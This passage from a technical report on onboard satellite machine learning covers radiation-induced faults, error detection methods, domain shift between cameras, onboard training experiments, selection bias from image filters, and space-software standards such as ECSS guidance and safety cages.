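| Zynq UltraScale+, image classifier | 3.6 | 1.6 | Memon and colleagues |
| Versal, radio-signal classifier | 1 | 18.5 | Howe |

The chips ran different workloads under protons of different energies, so small differences between rows mean little, but every row implies at most a few failures a year. In *When Linux Meets Radiation*, Memon and colleagues quote a separate estimate of under four reboots a year for a close relative of the TX2 running a hardened version of Linux in the space station's orbit.

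Dunne predicts that a Myriad 2 in the space station's orbit would have about 0.76 upsets a day when running Inception V3, a large image classifier, and 73 a day when running a small three-layer network. The small network probably has more upsets because its weights stay in the chip's caches, which are 10 to 100 times as sensitive as the main memory. Dunne also predicts about one upset per 100,000 runs of Inception V3, so the daily figure seems to assume that the chip runs continuously. A satellite that ran Inception V3 on 1,000 images a day would average one upset about every 100 days.

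Wyrwas (2019), in *Proton Testing of nVidia Jetson TX2*, had to power-cycle the module after every run because the beam had stopped it each time. A second module failed permanently in its first run, after a dose of only about 60 rad, and Wyrwas had not yet found the cause. The range in the table comes from two ways of averaging. Wyrwas averaged the cross sections of 11 runs, which gives short runs too much weight. Dividing the 11 interrupts by the total exposure gives about half that value. For the newer Jetson Orin NX, *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) used the processor's own error reports to trace where interrupts began.

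Beam tests can also leave lasting damage. After the proton test, some bits in the Myriad 2's main memory kept failing, and they failed more often when the chip was warmer. This could matter on a small satellite, where inference heats the computer.

Direct evidence from orbit is scarcer. *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory* (2025) reports radiation faults in two FPGA computers, each with four copies of its processor, that spent 13 months on the space station.

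### Crashes and plausible wrong answers

A satellite can detect a model crash with a watchdog, a timer that restarts a program when it stops responding. The restart usually gets the model running again with the loss of a few images. A wrong output that arrives on time and in the right format doesn't trigger the watchdog.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) recorded both kinds of failure. They put a board with a Zynq UltraScale+, a chip that combines an FPGA with ordinary processors, in a proton beam while it repeatedly classified the same ten photographs in blocks of 100. Classification stopped seven times, and the team had to restart the program, reboot the board or, once, cut the power.

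In another block, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten photographs showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log showed no related error, the power readings were normal, and a memory test just before the block had passed. The error continued until the software reloaded the accelerator and the model on schedule. The next block failed to finish, so the reload may not have cleared the fault. A different block returned three wrong answers. The team kept the answers from only 62 of 92 blocks, so it may have missed other cases.

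All nine failures happened under a wide beam that covered the processor, memory and surrounding circuits. A narrower beam aimed at the processor caused none. This suggests that irradiating the rest of the board contributed to the failures, but the team always used the narrow beam first, so accumulated dose could also explain the difference.

The ratio of crashes to silent errors varies widely between tests. In a neutron test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, summarised by Memon and colleagues, 5,985 runs of an image classifier produced 89 crashes and 46 wrong classes. In another 2,886 runs, the output values changed but the class did not. In a test by Sabogal and colleagues, with error-correcting memory and regular repair of part of the FPGA, 25 runs gave wrong outputs and only one hung. Part of the variation comes from Linux, which one neutron study found to cause more interrupts without a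 comparable change in silent errors. An operator therefore can't estimate the number of wrong answers from the number of reboots.

The harm from a silent error depends mostly on how long it lasts. The cloud filter in the earlier example receives 400 clear images a day and wrongly deletes 4 of them when the hardware is working properly, or 1,460 a year. If a fault made it classify every image as cloudy, it would delete 2,800 clear images in a week. If the satellite detected and cleared the fault within one orbit, it would lose fewer than 30. A fault that makes a ship detector always report no ships is harder to notice, since an empty sea is a normal result.

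### Ways to catch or repair faults

| Method | Main cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Typically 8 extra bits per 64 | One flipped bit per word | Errors in calculation |
| Reloading the weights | Time and a clean stored copy | Flipped weights, from then on | Faults elsewhere, and earlier answers |
| Checksums on calculations | Some extra arithmetic | Wrong sums within a layer | Errors outside the checked sums |
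| Two runs compared | About half the speed | Errors in one run | Faults that both runs share |
| Three copies and a vote | About three times the hardware or time | One faulty copy, and corrects it | Faults in two copies or in the vote |
| Range check | Very little | Values far outside the normal range | Plausible wrong values |
| Test image with a known answer | One extra run per test | Lasting faults that change that answer | Short faults between tests |

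The Myriad 2's main memory had several orders of magnitude fewer upsets per bit than its other memories because it had error correction. Many commercial parts on small satellites lack error correction, as did the main memory on the board that output "bird". That board's small on-chip memory did have it, and a corrected error was logged at the same address in nine blocks. The hardware passes the right value to the program but leaves the bad bit in place, so a second flip in the same word could make the error uncorrectable. Software therefore needs to rewrite the memory periodically, a process called scrubbing.

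Error correction also works less well when one particle flips several bits in the same word. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, propose a repair that needs no spare copy. They train a network so that each row of weights follows a smooth pattern. A flipped weight then stands out, and software replaces it with a value that fits the pattern. In simulations on six small networks that estimate quantities, the training and repair together made the time a satellite could go between reloads, before the error grew by 5 percent, about twice as long. Standard error correction made it 1.6 times as long.

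The comparison assumes that about a third of particles flip several adjacent bits. When Mayo, Durán and colleagues irradiated a Versal's configuration memory with heavy ions, they saw clusters of up to four flipped cells but never two in the same word, so standard error correction would work better on a chip like that than in the simulation.

Reloading a model from storage works only if the stored copy is intact. The SpIRIT payload keeps a list of its files with a hash for each, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the hash no longer matches, the file has changed. Reloading a model of a few megabytes takes little time, but it doesn't refresh the operating system or the rest of the memory. Memon and colleagues recommend escalating from restarting the program to reloading the model and the FPGA's configuration, then rebooting, and finally cutting the power.

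Checksums can also catch errors in the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 3, and two outputs. The weights for the first output are 4 and 1, which gives 11, and the weights for the second are 5 and 2, which gives 16. Before launch, engineers add the two sets of weights to get 9 and 3. The satellite computes 2 × 9 + 3 × 3 = 27, which should equal the sum of the outputs, 11 + 16. If a flipped bit turns the 16 into 48, the outputs add up to 59 and the software repeats the calculation. With rounding or floating-point numbers, the check has to allow a small difference.

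Running the model twice catches errors that a checksum doesn't cover. Safe-NEureka, Tedeschi and colleagues' accelerator, can do the same calculation on its two halves at slightly different times and compare the results. In simulated faults, this cut faulty runs by 96 percent, but it also cut throughput by 48 percent and energy efficiency by 53 percent. The chip needs 15 percent more area than an unprotected design and is 5 percent slower when the two halves work separately. Two runs that read the same corrupted weight will give the same wrong answer, so the design also uses error-correcting memory.

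With three copies of a computation, the two correct copies can outvote a faulty one. In Brown's tests of a custom detector on the Versal, 2.55 percent of random bit flips affected the design, and triplication cut that share by a factor of four to five. The method in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) saves memory by triplicating only the most important weights. On an FPGA, triplication works best with scrubbing, which repeatedly corrects errors in the configuration memory, because otherwise faults build up until two copies are wrong. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025), a survey, found only one research group that had combined the two and measured the failure rate in a radiation beam.

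A range check would catch the weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸. It is less useful in an 8-bit network, where −123 is a valid value. Some designs instead clip unusual values. This works well for choosing a class, but Ma and Bloom point out that it can distort the estimates of a network that predicts a quantity, such as vegetation mass.

Of these methods, only the known-answer test checks the whole path from image to answer. Memon and colleagues suggest such tests but didn't try them. Running a clear test image after every 100 real ones would add about 1 percent to the satellite's processing work. The satellite could hold its deletions until the filter labeled the test image clear, so that a filter stuck on "cloudy" would delete nothing. A single test image can't reveal every fault. A filter stuck on "clear" would pass, for example, so the satellite would need a cloudy test image too.

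Tedeschi and colleagues argue that cloud filtering can tolerate occasional errors, and that satellites should reserve full duplication for tasks such as avoiding collisions. This is reasonable for a fault that spoils one tile and disappears, but not for one like the 39 birds, which repeats until something clears it. Even a cloud filter therefore needs a test that detects lasting faults and uses little compute.

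## Errors on unfamiliar scenes and data lost for good

A model can give wrong answers even when the hardware works perfectly, because the images it receives in orbit differ from those it was trained on. This difference, called domain shift, is common on satellites. A new camera has taken no pictures before launch, so developers have to train on another satellite's images. Ground centres have usually corrected those images, whereas a model on board may receive raw data. After launch, the seasons change, the camera ages, and the satellite flies over landscapes missing from the training set.

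### What a new camera changes

*Enhancing Maritime Situational Awareness through End-to-End Onboard Raw Data Analysis* (Del Prete, Salvoldi and colleagues, 2024) describes raw images from VENµS, a French and Israeli satellite that monitors vegetation. The images contain stray light that hides features on the ground and spikes that distort four neighbouring pixels at a time, in addition to the usual stripes and misaligned colour bands. The average box around a ship is only 14 by 18 pixels, so a shift of one pixel between bands can substantially worsen ship detection. Raw Sentinel-2 images are cleaner because the satellite evens out its detectors' responses before compressing the data.

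A satellite can't simply repeat the ground centre's corrections, because some steps need too much computing and others need information that is usually not on board, such as the strength and angle of the sunlight (Meoni, Del Prete and colleagues, 2025, *E2E*).

Even corrected images differ between satellites. Two cameras may both have a "red" band but respond to slightly different wavelengths, with different noise and pixel sizes. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* adds that two copies of the same camera can differ because of manufacturing variations and later drift. An operator with ten satellites of the same design therefore can't assume that a model tested on one will work equally well on the others.

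### How far accuracy falls

The same paper measures the effect with Landsat 9 standing in for the new satellite. The team trained networks to label Sentinel-2 images as cloudy or clear, using CloudScout's threshold of 70 percent cloud, and tested them on Landsat 9 images. Some networks used three colour bands and others used all eight bands that the two satellites share. The team tested both CloudScout's design and ResNet50, a standard network about 18 times larger. False rejections are clear images that the network labelled cloudy, given as a share of all images.

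| Network | Accuracy, Sentinel-2 | Accuracy, Landsat 9 | False rejections, Sentinel-2 | False rejections, Landsat 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudScout design, 3 bands | 92.1% | 66.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| CloudScout design, 8 bands | 92.4% | 52.0% | 4.5% | 48.0% |
| ResNet50, 3 bands | 93.1% | 90.8% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet50, 8 bands | 93.8% | 56.8% | 2.4% | 43.2% |

All of the eight-band CloudScout network's errors on Landsat 9 were clear images classified as cloudy. If about half of the test images were clear, the network classified almost everything as cloudy, and a satellite using it to delete cloudy images would have lost nearly every clear one. The three-band version also did badly, but almost all of its errors were missed clouds, which waste downlink without losing useful data.

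The four networks scored within two points of each other on Sentinel-2, so a developer could not have known from those scores alone which network would fail. Networks trained on Landsat 9 also lost between 7 and 33 points of accuracy when tested on Sentinel-2.

How well a model transfers to another satellite's images also depends on the task. When Du, Del Prete and colleagues moved their compressed foundation model from Sentinel-2 images to Kanyini images, its accuracy on cloud tiles fell by 48 points, but its flood maps improved slightly.

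Studies that compare raw with corrected images report much smaller losses. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) took 47 Maxar scenes with more than 24,000 ships and made them blurrier, noisier and coarser. When the team cut the signal-to-noise ratio to about a third, one detector's average precision fell only from 37.0 to 35.5 percent. Doubling the pixel size from 1 m to 2 m typically lowered average precision by 3.9 to 7.8 points, and severe blur and noise together caused the largest losses. The team trained each detector only once per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

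*Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) reports that a similar score fell by 2.6 percent with typical sensor degradation and by 8.6 percent with heavy degradation, which also reduced precision by 22.8 percent. Running a light restoration program before the detector recovered nearly all of the 2.6 percent loss.

Both teams trained a new detector for each kind of image, so their results show how much useful information a degraded image still contains, but not how well a detector trained on clean images handles degraded ones. Together with the cloud tests, the results suggest that training on similar images can avoid much of the error caused by domain shift, because the raw image still holds most of what a detector needs.

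Even a detector trained on raw images may need a new confidence threshold. *Explaining raw data complexity to improve satellite onboard processing* (2025) found that such a detector still located most ships, but with lower precision and confidence. A threshold chosen on corrected images could reject real ships, as happened after quantization.

### The marine application on Φsat-2

The marine application on Φsat-2 passed its software tests but failed on real images. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* calls these tests functional validation, which checks that the program runs to completion and gives the same output as a reference copy on the ground. The application's anomaly scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the reference by 0.0006 on average, and its labels for sea, oil, algae and sediment differed on 0.04 percent of nearly 17 million pixels.

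Scientific validation means checking whether the output matches what is in the water. The application failed this check because it mistook normal sea for sediment, and the copy on the ground made the same mistakes. A mismatch in units was probably part of the cause. The simulated training images recorded reflectance, while the satellite's images still recorded radiance. The team divided the real values by 4,095, the largest 12-bit number, to fit them into the same range, but this did not make the two quantities equivalent. The simulated images were also made from Sentinel-2 data, whose pixels are 10 to 60 m wide, so they lacked the detail that Φsat-2 captures with its 4.75 m pixels.

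The team judged the failure by eye on two images, so there is no accuracy figure for the original version on real data. It then retrained the application on 16 real images and tested it on 8 others. The new anomaly detector found 89 percent of the anomalous patches with no false alarms, giving an F1 score of 94 percent. On simulated images, the original detector had scored 72 percent for algae and 60 percent for sediment.

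The new test was easier, however. The team left out pixels that experts could not label with confidence, dropped oil spills, and had only two test images with algae or sediment. By October 2026 it had not yet uploaded the retrained version.

### Adapting the model to the camera

Simulated images are often the only option before launch. The marine team used them to choose a network of the right size and to estimate that a full image would take about five minutes to process. But a simulator reproduces only the camera differences that its designers know about and can model.

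If the camera is already flying, developers can train on its raw data. Meoni and colleagues trained a classifier on raw Sentinel-2 data to find fires and volcanic hot spots. Their only correction was a rough alignment of three bands, using shifts calculated in advance. The classifier scored 0.854 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The test patches came from places outside the training set, but only 34 of them showed a hot spot. The program took 1.8 seconds to process an area that the satellite takes 3.6 seconds to record.

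Del Prete and colleagues avoided most of the alignment problem by using a single near-infrared band. Their ship detector reached an F1 score of about 0.85 on raw VENµS images and 0.70 on raw Sentinel-2 images. Adding more VENµS bands raised the score by about two points at most, which they considered too little to justify aligning the bands on board.

OroraTech's wildfire detector uses the same approach across a constellation. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) reports that the detector was trained and tested on 839 uncalibrated scenes taken by nine of the company's satellites over two years, so the data include several seasons and the differences between copies of the camera.

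A new mission can collect labelled images in its first months and then update the model. The cloud study did this with Landsat 9 images, changing only the weights that most influenced the network's predictions. Updating a quarter of the weights in the eight-band CloudScout network raised its accuracy from 52 to 90 percent and cut false rejections from 48 to 1.2 percent, the limit CloudScout's designers had set. For ResNet50, updating 1 percent of the weights was enough. That is about 0.5 MB, which would take about 15 seconds to upload at the 256 kbit/s assumed earlier, compared with more than 24 minutes for the whole network.

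Adaptation can also make a filter delete more good images. It raised the three-band CloudScout network's accuracy from 66 to 89 percent, but it also raised false rejections from 0.8 to 7.6 percent. An operator who checked only accuracy would have uploaded the adapted version and lost over nine times as many good images.

The satellite can also adapt the model without labels. Many networks rescale their internal values using averages from the training images, and the satellite can update those averages from the new images. Two methods of this kind raised the eight-band network's accuracy to only 57 and 64 percent. The network still wrongly rejected more than a third of all images, so labels are worth the effort to collect.

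### Training a cloud detector in orbit

Researchers from the University of Oxford, Trillium Technologies and ESA trained a cloud detector aboard the Italian company D-Orbit's ION SCV004 spacecraft, which launched in January 2022. *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (Růžička, Mateo-García et al., 2023) describes this as the first time a machine-learning model was trained on a satellite with only a small set of examples.

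Splitting the model in two made the task small enough for the spacecraft. A network called RaVAEn, trained beforehand on the ground, reduces each tile of 32 by 32 pixels to 128 numbers. A much smaller classifier then detects from those numbers whether the tile contains cloud. The spacecraft trained only this classifier, which has 129 adjustable values, one for each number plus a constant.

The classifier trained on 1,305 Sentinel-2 tiles, and one pass through them took 0.091 seconds. On other tiles, it reached a precision of 96.7 percent and a recall of 94.6 percent. RaVAEn took 0.11 seconds to process a 4.8 by 4.8 km area on the spacecraft's Myriad X chip.

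ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* says that onboard training lets a model adapt to changing conditions and to drift in the camera's calibration. The experiment didn't test this. Its tiles were corrected Sentinel-2 images that the team had prepared and labelled on the ground, so it included no data from a new camera. Růžička and colleagues describe the cloud task as a demonstration and were mostly interested in how long training took.

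Onboard training also saves very little uplink in this case. The 129 values take up about half a kilobyte, so a ground station could train the classifier and upload it in a fraction of a second. Onboard training could save downlink, because the training images can stay on board, but they still need reliable labels. Růžička and colleagues suggest getting these from places whose condition is known, reference targets carried by the instrument, or a better-equipped satellite.

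*Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Australian nanosatellite SpIRIT later trained a cloud detector on its own images. After initial training on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles, the detector was right on only 42 percent of 128 images from SpIRIT's cameras. Labelling every image cloudy would have scored 74 percent.

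SpIRIT could send down about 1 MB a day, and a full image took 6 to 7 MB, so sending all 128 images would have taken more than two years. The team got its labels from weather records instead. For each image, software looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around the location shown. If the points roughly agreed, their average decided the label. For the other 27 images, a person looked at a thumbnail.

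The team then picked the ten images where the weather records and the model disagreed most and uploaded only their labels. The satellite used these labels to retrain the last layer of its network. On 20 other images, the number of correct answers rose from 2 to 19.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that always answered "cloudy" would have got 17 of the 20 images right, and 16 of the labels came from weather records. Joukhadar and colleagues don't explain why nearly all of the gain came from recognising cloud when all ten training images were clear. The satellite failed soon afterwards, before it could return more results.

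### Wrong labels and deleted images

A wrong label assigned on the ground does little lasting harm as long as the image stays in the archive. If an operator receives 1,000 images a day and discovers after a month that its cloud detector was faulty, it can run a better one on all 30,000 images. This would take about 17 hours at two seconds per image, the speed of the CloudScout design on a small Ubotica board.

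If the satellite had deleted the images that the faulty detector called cloudy, the clear ones among them would have been lost permanently. An operator would notice within a day if the filter called everything cloudy, because no images would arrive, but a filter that fails only over snow could go unnoticed for years, since images of other places would keep arriving.

The images that reach the ground can be used to measure the filter's precision but not its recall. If a flood detector sends 82 images and 78 of them show floods, its precision is 95 percent whether it missed 5 floods or 500.

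### Selection bias in a science record

Researchers may draw the wrong conclusions from such a record. Suppose 100 floods happen each year, 80 along rivers and 20 in deserts, and a detector trained mostly on river floods finds 90 percent of the river floods but only 30 percent of the desert ones. The record then contains 72 river floods and 6 desert floods, so deserts appear to account for about 8 percent of floods instead of 20 percent.

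The next year the operator uploads a better model that finds 80 percent of desert floods. The record now shows 16, and desert floods seem to have almost tripled although nothing has changed on the ground. With a complete archive, researchers could run the new model over the old images and remove the false trend.

Detectors built to find anything unusual are meant to avoid errors on unfamiliar scenes, but they can miss things too. On simulated images, Φsat-2's marine application found only 2.8 percent of the patches with oil. A satellite that sent only the images this application flagged would record very few spills, and someone might conclude that the water was clean.

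Onboard selection also affects the data available to train the next model. The marine team left oil out of its retraining partly because real examples were hard to obtain, and a satellite that deleted most images of oil would make such examples even scarcer. Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit-AWARE*, call this a "self-blinding loop", in which a filter removes some of the evidence people would need to notice and correct its errors. They also point out that a filter can hide important images without rejecting them, by giving unimportant images such high priority that those images fill the downlink.

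The ten images used to train SpIRIT's new model were clear, but the old model classified all ten as cloudy after the team adjusted its threshold. If the satellite had used the old model to delete cloudy images, it would have deleted all the training data for the new one.

Developers can introduce a similar bias when they choose the images. Every scene in OroraTech's wildfire dataset contains at least one confirmed fire. This is a sensible way to collect examples when fire covers 0.018 percent of the pixels, but testing on such scenes gives less information about false alarms in regions with no fires.

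Geng and colleagues propose that the satellite always keep some images chosen without the model. In a test on disaster images where the satellite could send 10 percent of the data, their system delivered 14.3 percent more important images than a simpler one based on fixed rules. The test covers their whole system, including its monitoring and updates, so it doesn't show how much keeping these images contributed.

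An onboard filter could discard data that other users would later need. Raw data from the VENµS satellite went into an archive that ordinary users never saw, and years later Del Prete and colleagues used them to build a collection of 3,827 labelled ships. A filter that kept only clear views of plants would have discarded much of the sea around those ships.

### ESA's change of plan for Φsat-2

During the nine months of tests after launch, ESA dropped its plan to send down only the results of Φsat-2's onboard applications. Nicola Melega, the ESA engineer in charge of the tests, said the team had found "ways of making the mission more interesting for AI developers". Users now also get Level 1 products, the images that the applications analyse, and anyone who registers can download them for free.

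The decision proved useful for the marine application, which its developers retrained and tested on 24 Level 1 images. Under the original plan, they would have received maps that showed sediment across large areas of sea, but no images to check whether the sediment was real.

An uncompressed Φsat-2 image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels in eight bands takes about 200 MB at 12 bits per value, while a map of anomaly scores for its tiles takes only about 16 KB. Sending the images therefore uses far more of the link, which is easier to accept on a demonstration mission meant to find out what the technology can't yet do than on a commercial satellite that sells alerts.

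### Data lost for lack of a link

Supporters of onboard filtering can reply that a satellite with too little downlink loses data even without a filter. In the earlier example, the satellite took 1,000 images a day, 400 of them clear, and could send 74. Filtering raised the number of clear images that arrived from about 30 to 64. The filter's mistakes caused 4 of the 336 remaining losses, and the limited downlink caused the rest.

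On these numbers the reply is right, and refusing to filter would lose more. But the two kinds of loss affect the record differently. If the satellite picks its 74 images without regard to content, images of floods are as likely to be sent as any others, so a researcher can estimate the total from the sample. A filter's mistakes tend to be concentrated in particular places and conditions, and researchers can't correct for them without knowing which ones.

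Random selection is a poor way to find rare events, however. If 20 of the 1,000 images show a flood, a random 74 will include one or two of them on average, while a detector with 80 percent recall will send 16. A relief agency therefore needs the detector, but a researcher estimating how often floods happen needs a random sample. A satellite can serve both by choosing a few of its 74 images at random.

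Keeping the other images on board instead of deleting them lets people request them later, but only if the link has room at some point. SpIRIT stored its full images, and they were still on board when the satellite failed.

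## Testing a model before launch

An operator can prevent some of these losses by finding a model's weak points before launch, while the team can still retrain it and no images depend on its output. Space agencies have long tested flight software, but their usual methods check that a program follows its specification, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a cloud looks like.

### Correct code and wrong answers

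Engineers verify ordinary flight software by tracing each written requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and those lines to tests. Reviewers can then find requirements that have no code, code that serves no requirement, and branches that no test has run.

Suppose a satellite must delete any image with at least 70 percent cloud. A reviewer can trace this requirement to a line of code that compares the estimated cloud cover with 0.70. That line can be correct, and the satellite can still delete clear images because the estimate is wrong. The estimate comes from the network's weights. Even the small wildfire U-Net has about 150,000 of them, and none corresponds to a requirement such as "do not mistake snow for cloud". Counting the lines of code that tests run doesn't help much either, because the program does almost the same arithmetic for every image, so one test image can run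 nearly all of it.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which ESA, national agencies and companies agree on engineering standards, published its *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A) in 2024. The handbook explains that existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control programs, not systems that learn. The requirements cover properties such as reliability and portability but not the quality of the training data. A trained network with fixed weights is in fact deterministic, since it always gives the same answer for the same image, but its answers for untested images are uncertain.

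Ordinary verification still matters for the software around the network, such as the tiler and the command that deletes a file. ECSS advises applying the usual standards as far as possible. Φsat-2's marine application passed this kind of check but mistook normal sea for sediment.

### Binding rules and advice

ECSS standards bind a supplier when a customer writes them into a contract. ECSS describes their requirements as mainly a "contractual reference" and keeps guidance separate. According to its FAQ, ECSS has no plans for a certification scheme, so no ECSS office approves a model for flight.

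The general software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, is contractual. ECSS (2025) revised it on 30 April 2025 and added an annex on verifying code. The machine learning handbook is advice, written by a working group led by Airbus with members from ESA, the French and German space agencies and several companies (ESA, *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*).

ECSS plans to follow the handbook with a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on engineering, verifying and validating machine learning software. ECSS (2025) marked it as in production or planned in a chart dated October 2025. It was still missing from ECSS's list of published standards, *Space engineering*, which carried a notice from June 2026. ECSS is also reorganising all its standards into a new edition, Issue D, first promised for early 2026 and then for the end of the year. Until the machine learning standard appears, a customer who wants binding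 rules for a model has to write them into the contract.

In April 2025, ESA began funding a project with KP Labs, which built PhiSat-2's cloud detector, and Airbus Defence and Space. The partners hope to extend the handbook and move towards an industry-wide standard. ESA lists three test cases: finding anomalies in a satellite's telemetry, navigating by camera, and Earth observation. The two talks the partners scheduled for April and May 2026 were about telemetry, so they would not have covered how to test a cloud filter.

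NASA's general software rules, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022. They require the agency's project managers to keep requirements, design, code and tests traceable to one another, with stricter demands for more important software. These rules leave the same gap as the European ones. In its handbook, ECSS wrote that no space agency had yet finished standards for qualifying AI and that each project had to define its own. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent American proposal from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation.

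Civil aviation is working on a comparable standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which does not apply to satellites. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* explains that the standard will at first cover only supervised learning that finishes before the product enters service. The working group aimed to publish it in mid-2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *AI/ML and Autonomy in Avionics*.

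| Document | Status | Binding on a satellite project? |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1, software | In force since April 2025 | Yes, if the contract cites it |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, machine learning handbook | Published November 2024 | No, advice |
| ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, machine learning standard | Not on the published list in June 2026 | Not before publication |
| NPR 7150.2D, NASA software rules | In effect since March 2022 | Yes, on NASA projects |
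| ED-324/ARP6983, aviation | In development in 2026 | No |

### Qualifying the data

ECSS starts with the data, because they determine what the model learns. The team writes down the conditions the model will work in, called the operational design domain. For a cloud filter, these include the range of sun angles, the seasons, the kinds of ground and the amount of noise expected from an ageing camera. The team then checks that the images cover all these conditions. ECSS suggests a formal Data Readiness Review before anyone chooses a network.

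Most missions have to combine several sources of test images, because each has a weakness. Images the camera has taken in orbit are the most representative, but a new camera has none. Simulated images come with labels and can be made in any quantity, but it is hard to measure how far they differ from real ones. Pictures taken with the real camera in a laboratory show its true noise, but not the light and temperatures of space.

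ECSS also asks for a record of every operation applied to the data, which could have exposed the mismatch in units on Φsat-2. A related mistake is to scale new images with their own minimum and maximum instead of those of the training set. The network then receives different values for the same ground from one scene to the next.

The team divides the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the threshold, and a test set used once, at the end. ECSS mentions splits of 80-10-10 or 70-20-10 percent for collections under 10,000 images and 98-1-1 for collections above a million. These splits can still leave the test set too small. Ten percent of 2,000 images is 200, which is too few to show an error rate below 1 percent.

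### How critical the software is

ECSS sorts software into four categories, A to D, based on how severe the consequences of a failure could be and whether anything else would prevent them. The handbook covers B, C and D. The table shows where three uses of an onboard model would probably fall.

| What the model does | Worst likely effect | Category without other protection | Category with it |
|---|---|---|---|
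| Labels images, and the satellite sends them all | Minor loss | D | D |
| Deletes images | Major loss of the mission's data | C | D |
| Turns the satellite | Loss of the satellite, for example through a flat battery | B | C |

The protection can be hardware, a human procedure, or other software. Protective software takes the category the model would have had without it. For example, if a program lowers an image filter from category C to D by guarding against excessive deletion, that program is category C, and its developers have to meet the stricter requirements.

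Fire-alert software is harder to assign to a criticality category. If a fire service relied on one satellite alone, a missed fire could lead to deaths. ECSS ranks loss of life as catastrophic, which would put the software in category A, which the handbook does not cover. If lookouts and other satellites provided backup, the same model could be in category B.

### A safety cage for an image filter

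A safety cage is conventional software that checks a model's output and overrides it if it falls outside set limits. The cage either blocks a change or forces one, and it must act in time to prevent harm. ECSS describes a cage for a spacecraft approaching another object in orbit. A network estimates the distance from pictures, a Kalman filter calculates the interval where the distance should lie, and the spacecraft raises an alarm if the estimate falls outside it. In a project described in ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-087 bis* (2026), a cage monitors a satellite-navigation program and a machine-learning program that uses camera images, and adjusts how much each contributes to the position.

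The harm to avoid with an image filter is permanently deleting clear images. Keeping an image is safe while there is room to store it, so the cage only has to block deletions. The checks below apply ECSS's method to the day with 1,000 images, 600 of them cloudy. The limits are illustrative.

| Check | Condition | What the satellite does |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A band is missing, or the average brightness is outside the range of the test images | Keeps the image |
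| Place | The image shows an area on a stored map of snow, ice and salt flats | Keeps the image |
| Brightness | Fewer than half of the pixels exceed a fixed brightness | Keeps the image |
| Count | The filter has rejected more than 80 of the last 100 images | Stops all deletions and alerts the operator |
| Delay | The filter rejected the image less than two days ago | Holds the image |

The place check saves clear images but sends more cloudy ones to the ground. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images show mapped areas, and 60 of those are cloudy. The filter may do as badly there as CloudScout did on its difficult images, catching a quarter of the cloudy images and rejecting an eighth of the clear ones. Elsewhere it catches 90 percent of the cloudy images and rejects 1 percent of the clear ones. Without the map, the satellite would drop 501 cloudy images and about 9 clear ones. With the map, it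 would drop 486 cloudy images and about 4 clear ones. The check would therefore save 5 clear images a day and add 15 cloudy ones, or 20 GB, to the downlink.

In normal use, the filter rejects about 49 of every 100 images. If a fault made it call every image cloudy, the count would pass 80 after about 76 images, or just under two hours, even if the brightness check blocked nothing. The filter would have rejected about 27 clear images by then, but the delay would have kept all of them in storage. Keeping two days of rejected images takes about 1.3 TB of storage, which a small satellite may not have.

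Building the cage from simple rules lets engineers trace each of these checks to a line of code and use ordinary verification to determine whether the cage works. ECSS advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". A second cloud network trained on the same images would probably make the same mistakes over snow.

The checks on the filter's decisions must be loose enough for the filter to save some downlink, so they also let some errors through. For example, if the filter rejected 5 percent of clear images of pale farmland, each rejection might pass every check. The checks limit the damage from large failures, but only tests on labelled images can find smaller ones.

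A model that turns the satellite needs different limits, such as a maximum roll angle, a minimum battery level and a list of planned pictures that it may not replace. If a command breaks one of them, the satellite goes back to the schedule made on the ground.

### Requirements stated as tolerable losses

Testing starts with a requirement, and a general score makes a poor one. ECSS suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an F1 score above 0.9 is very good and one below 0.8 is too low, but adds that the right level depends on the application.

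| Filter | Cloudy images dropped, of 600 | Clear images lost, of 400 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 540 | 4 | 0.944 |
| Aggressive | 582 | 40 | 0.953 |

Both count as very good, and the aggressive filter scores higher although it deletes ten times as many clear images. The operator can avoid this problem by setting limits on what it is willing to lose. For example, it could require that the satellite delete at most 1 percent of clear images, both overall and in each kind of landscape that matters to a customer. An alert service can set a limit on missed fires and on false alarms per week. An operator that lets a model aim the camera can limit the number of planned pictures lost to false alarms.

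### Keeping test scenes apart

A test shows how a model handles new images only if the test images are new to it. The usual failure, which ECSS calls data leakage, is that information from the test set gets into training. This can happen when a team makes altered copies of its images before dividing them into training and test sets, because copies of the same image can end up in both. CloudScout's team apparently divided its noisy copies this way.

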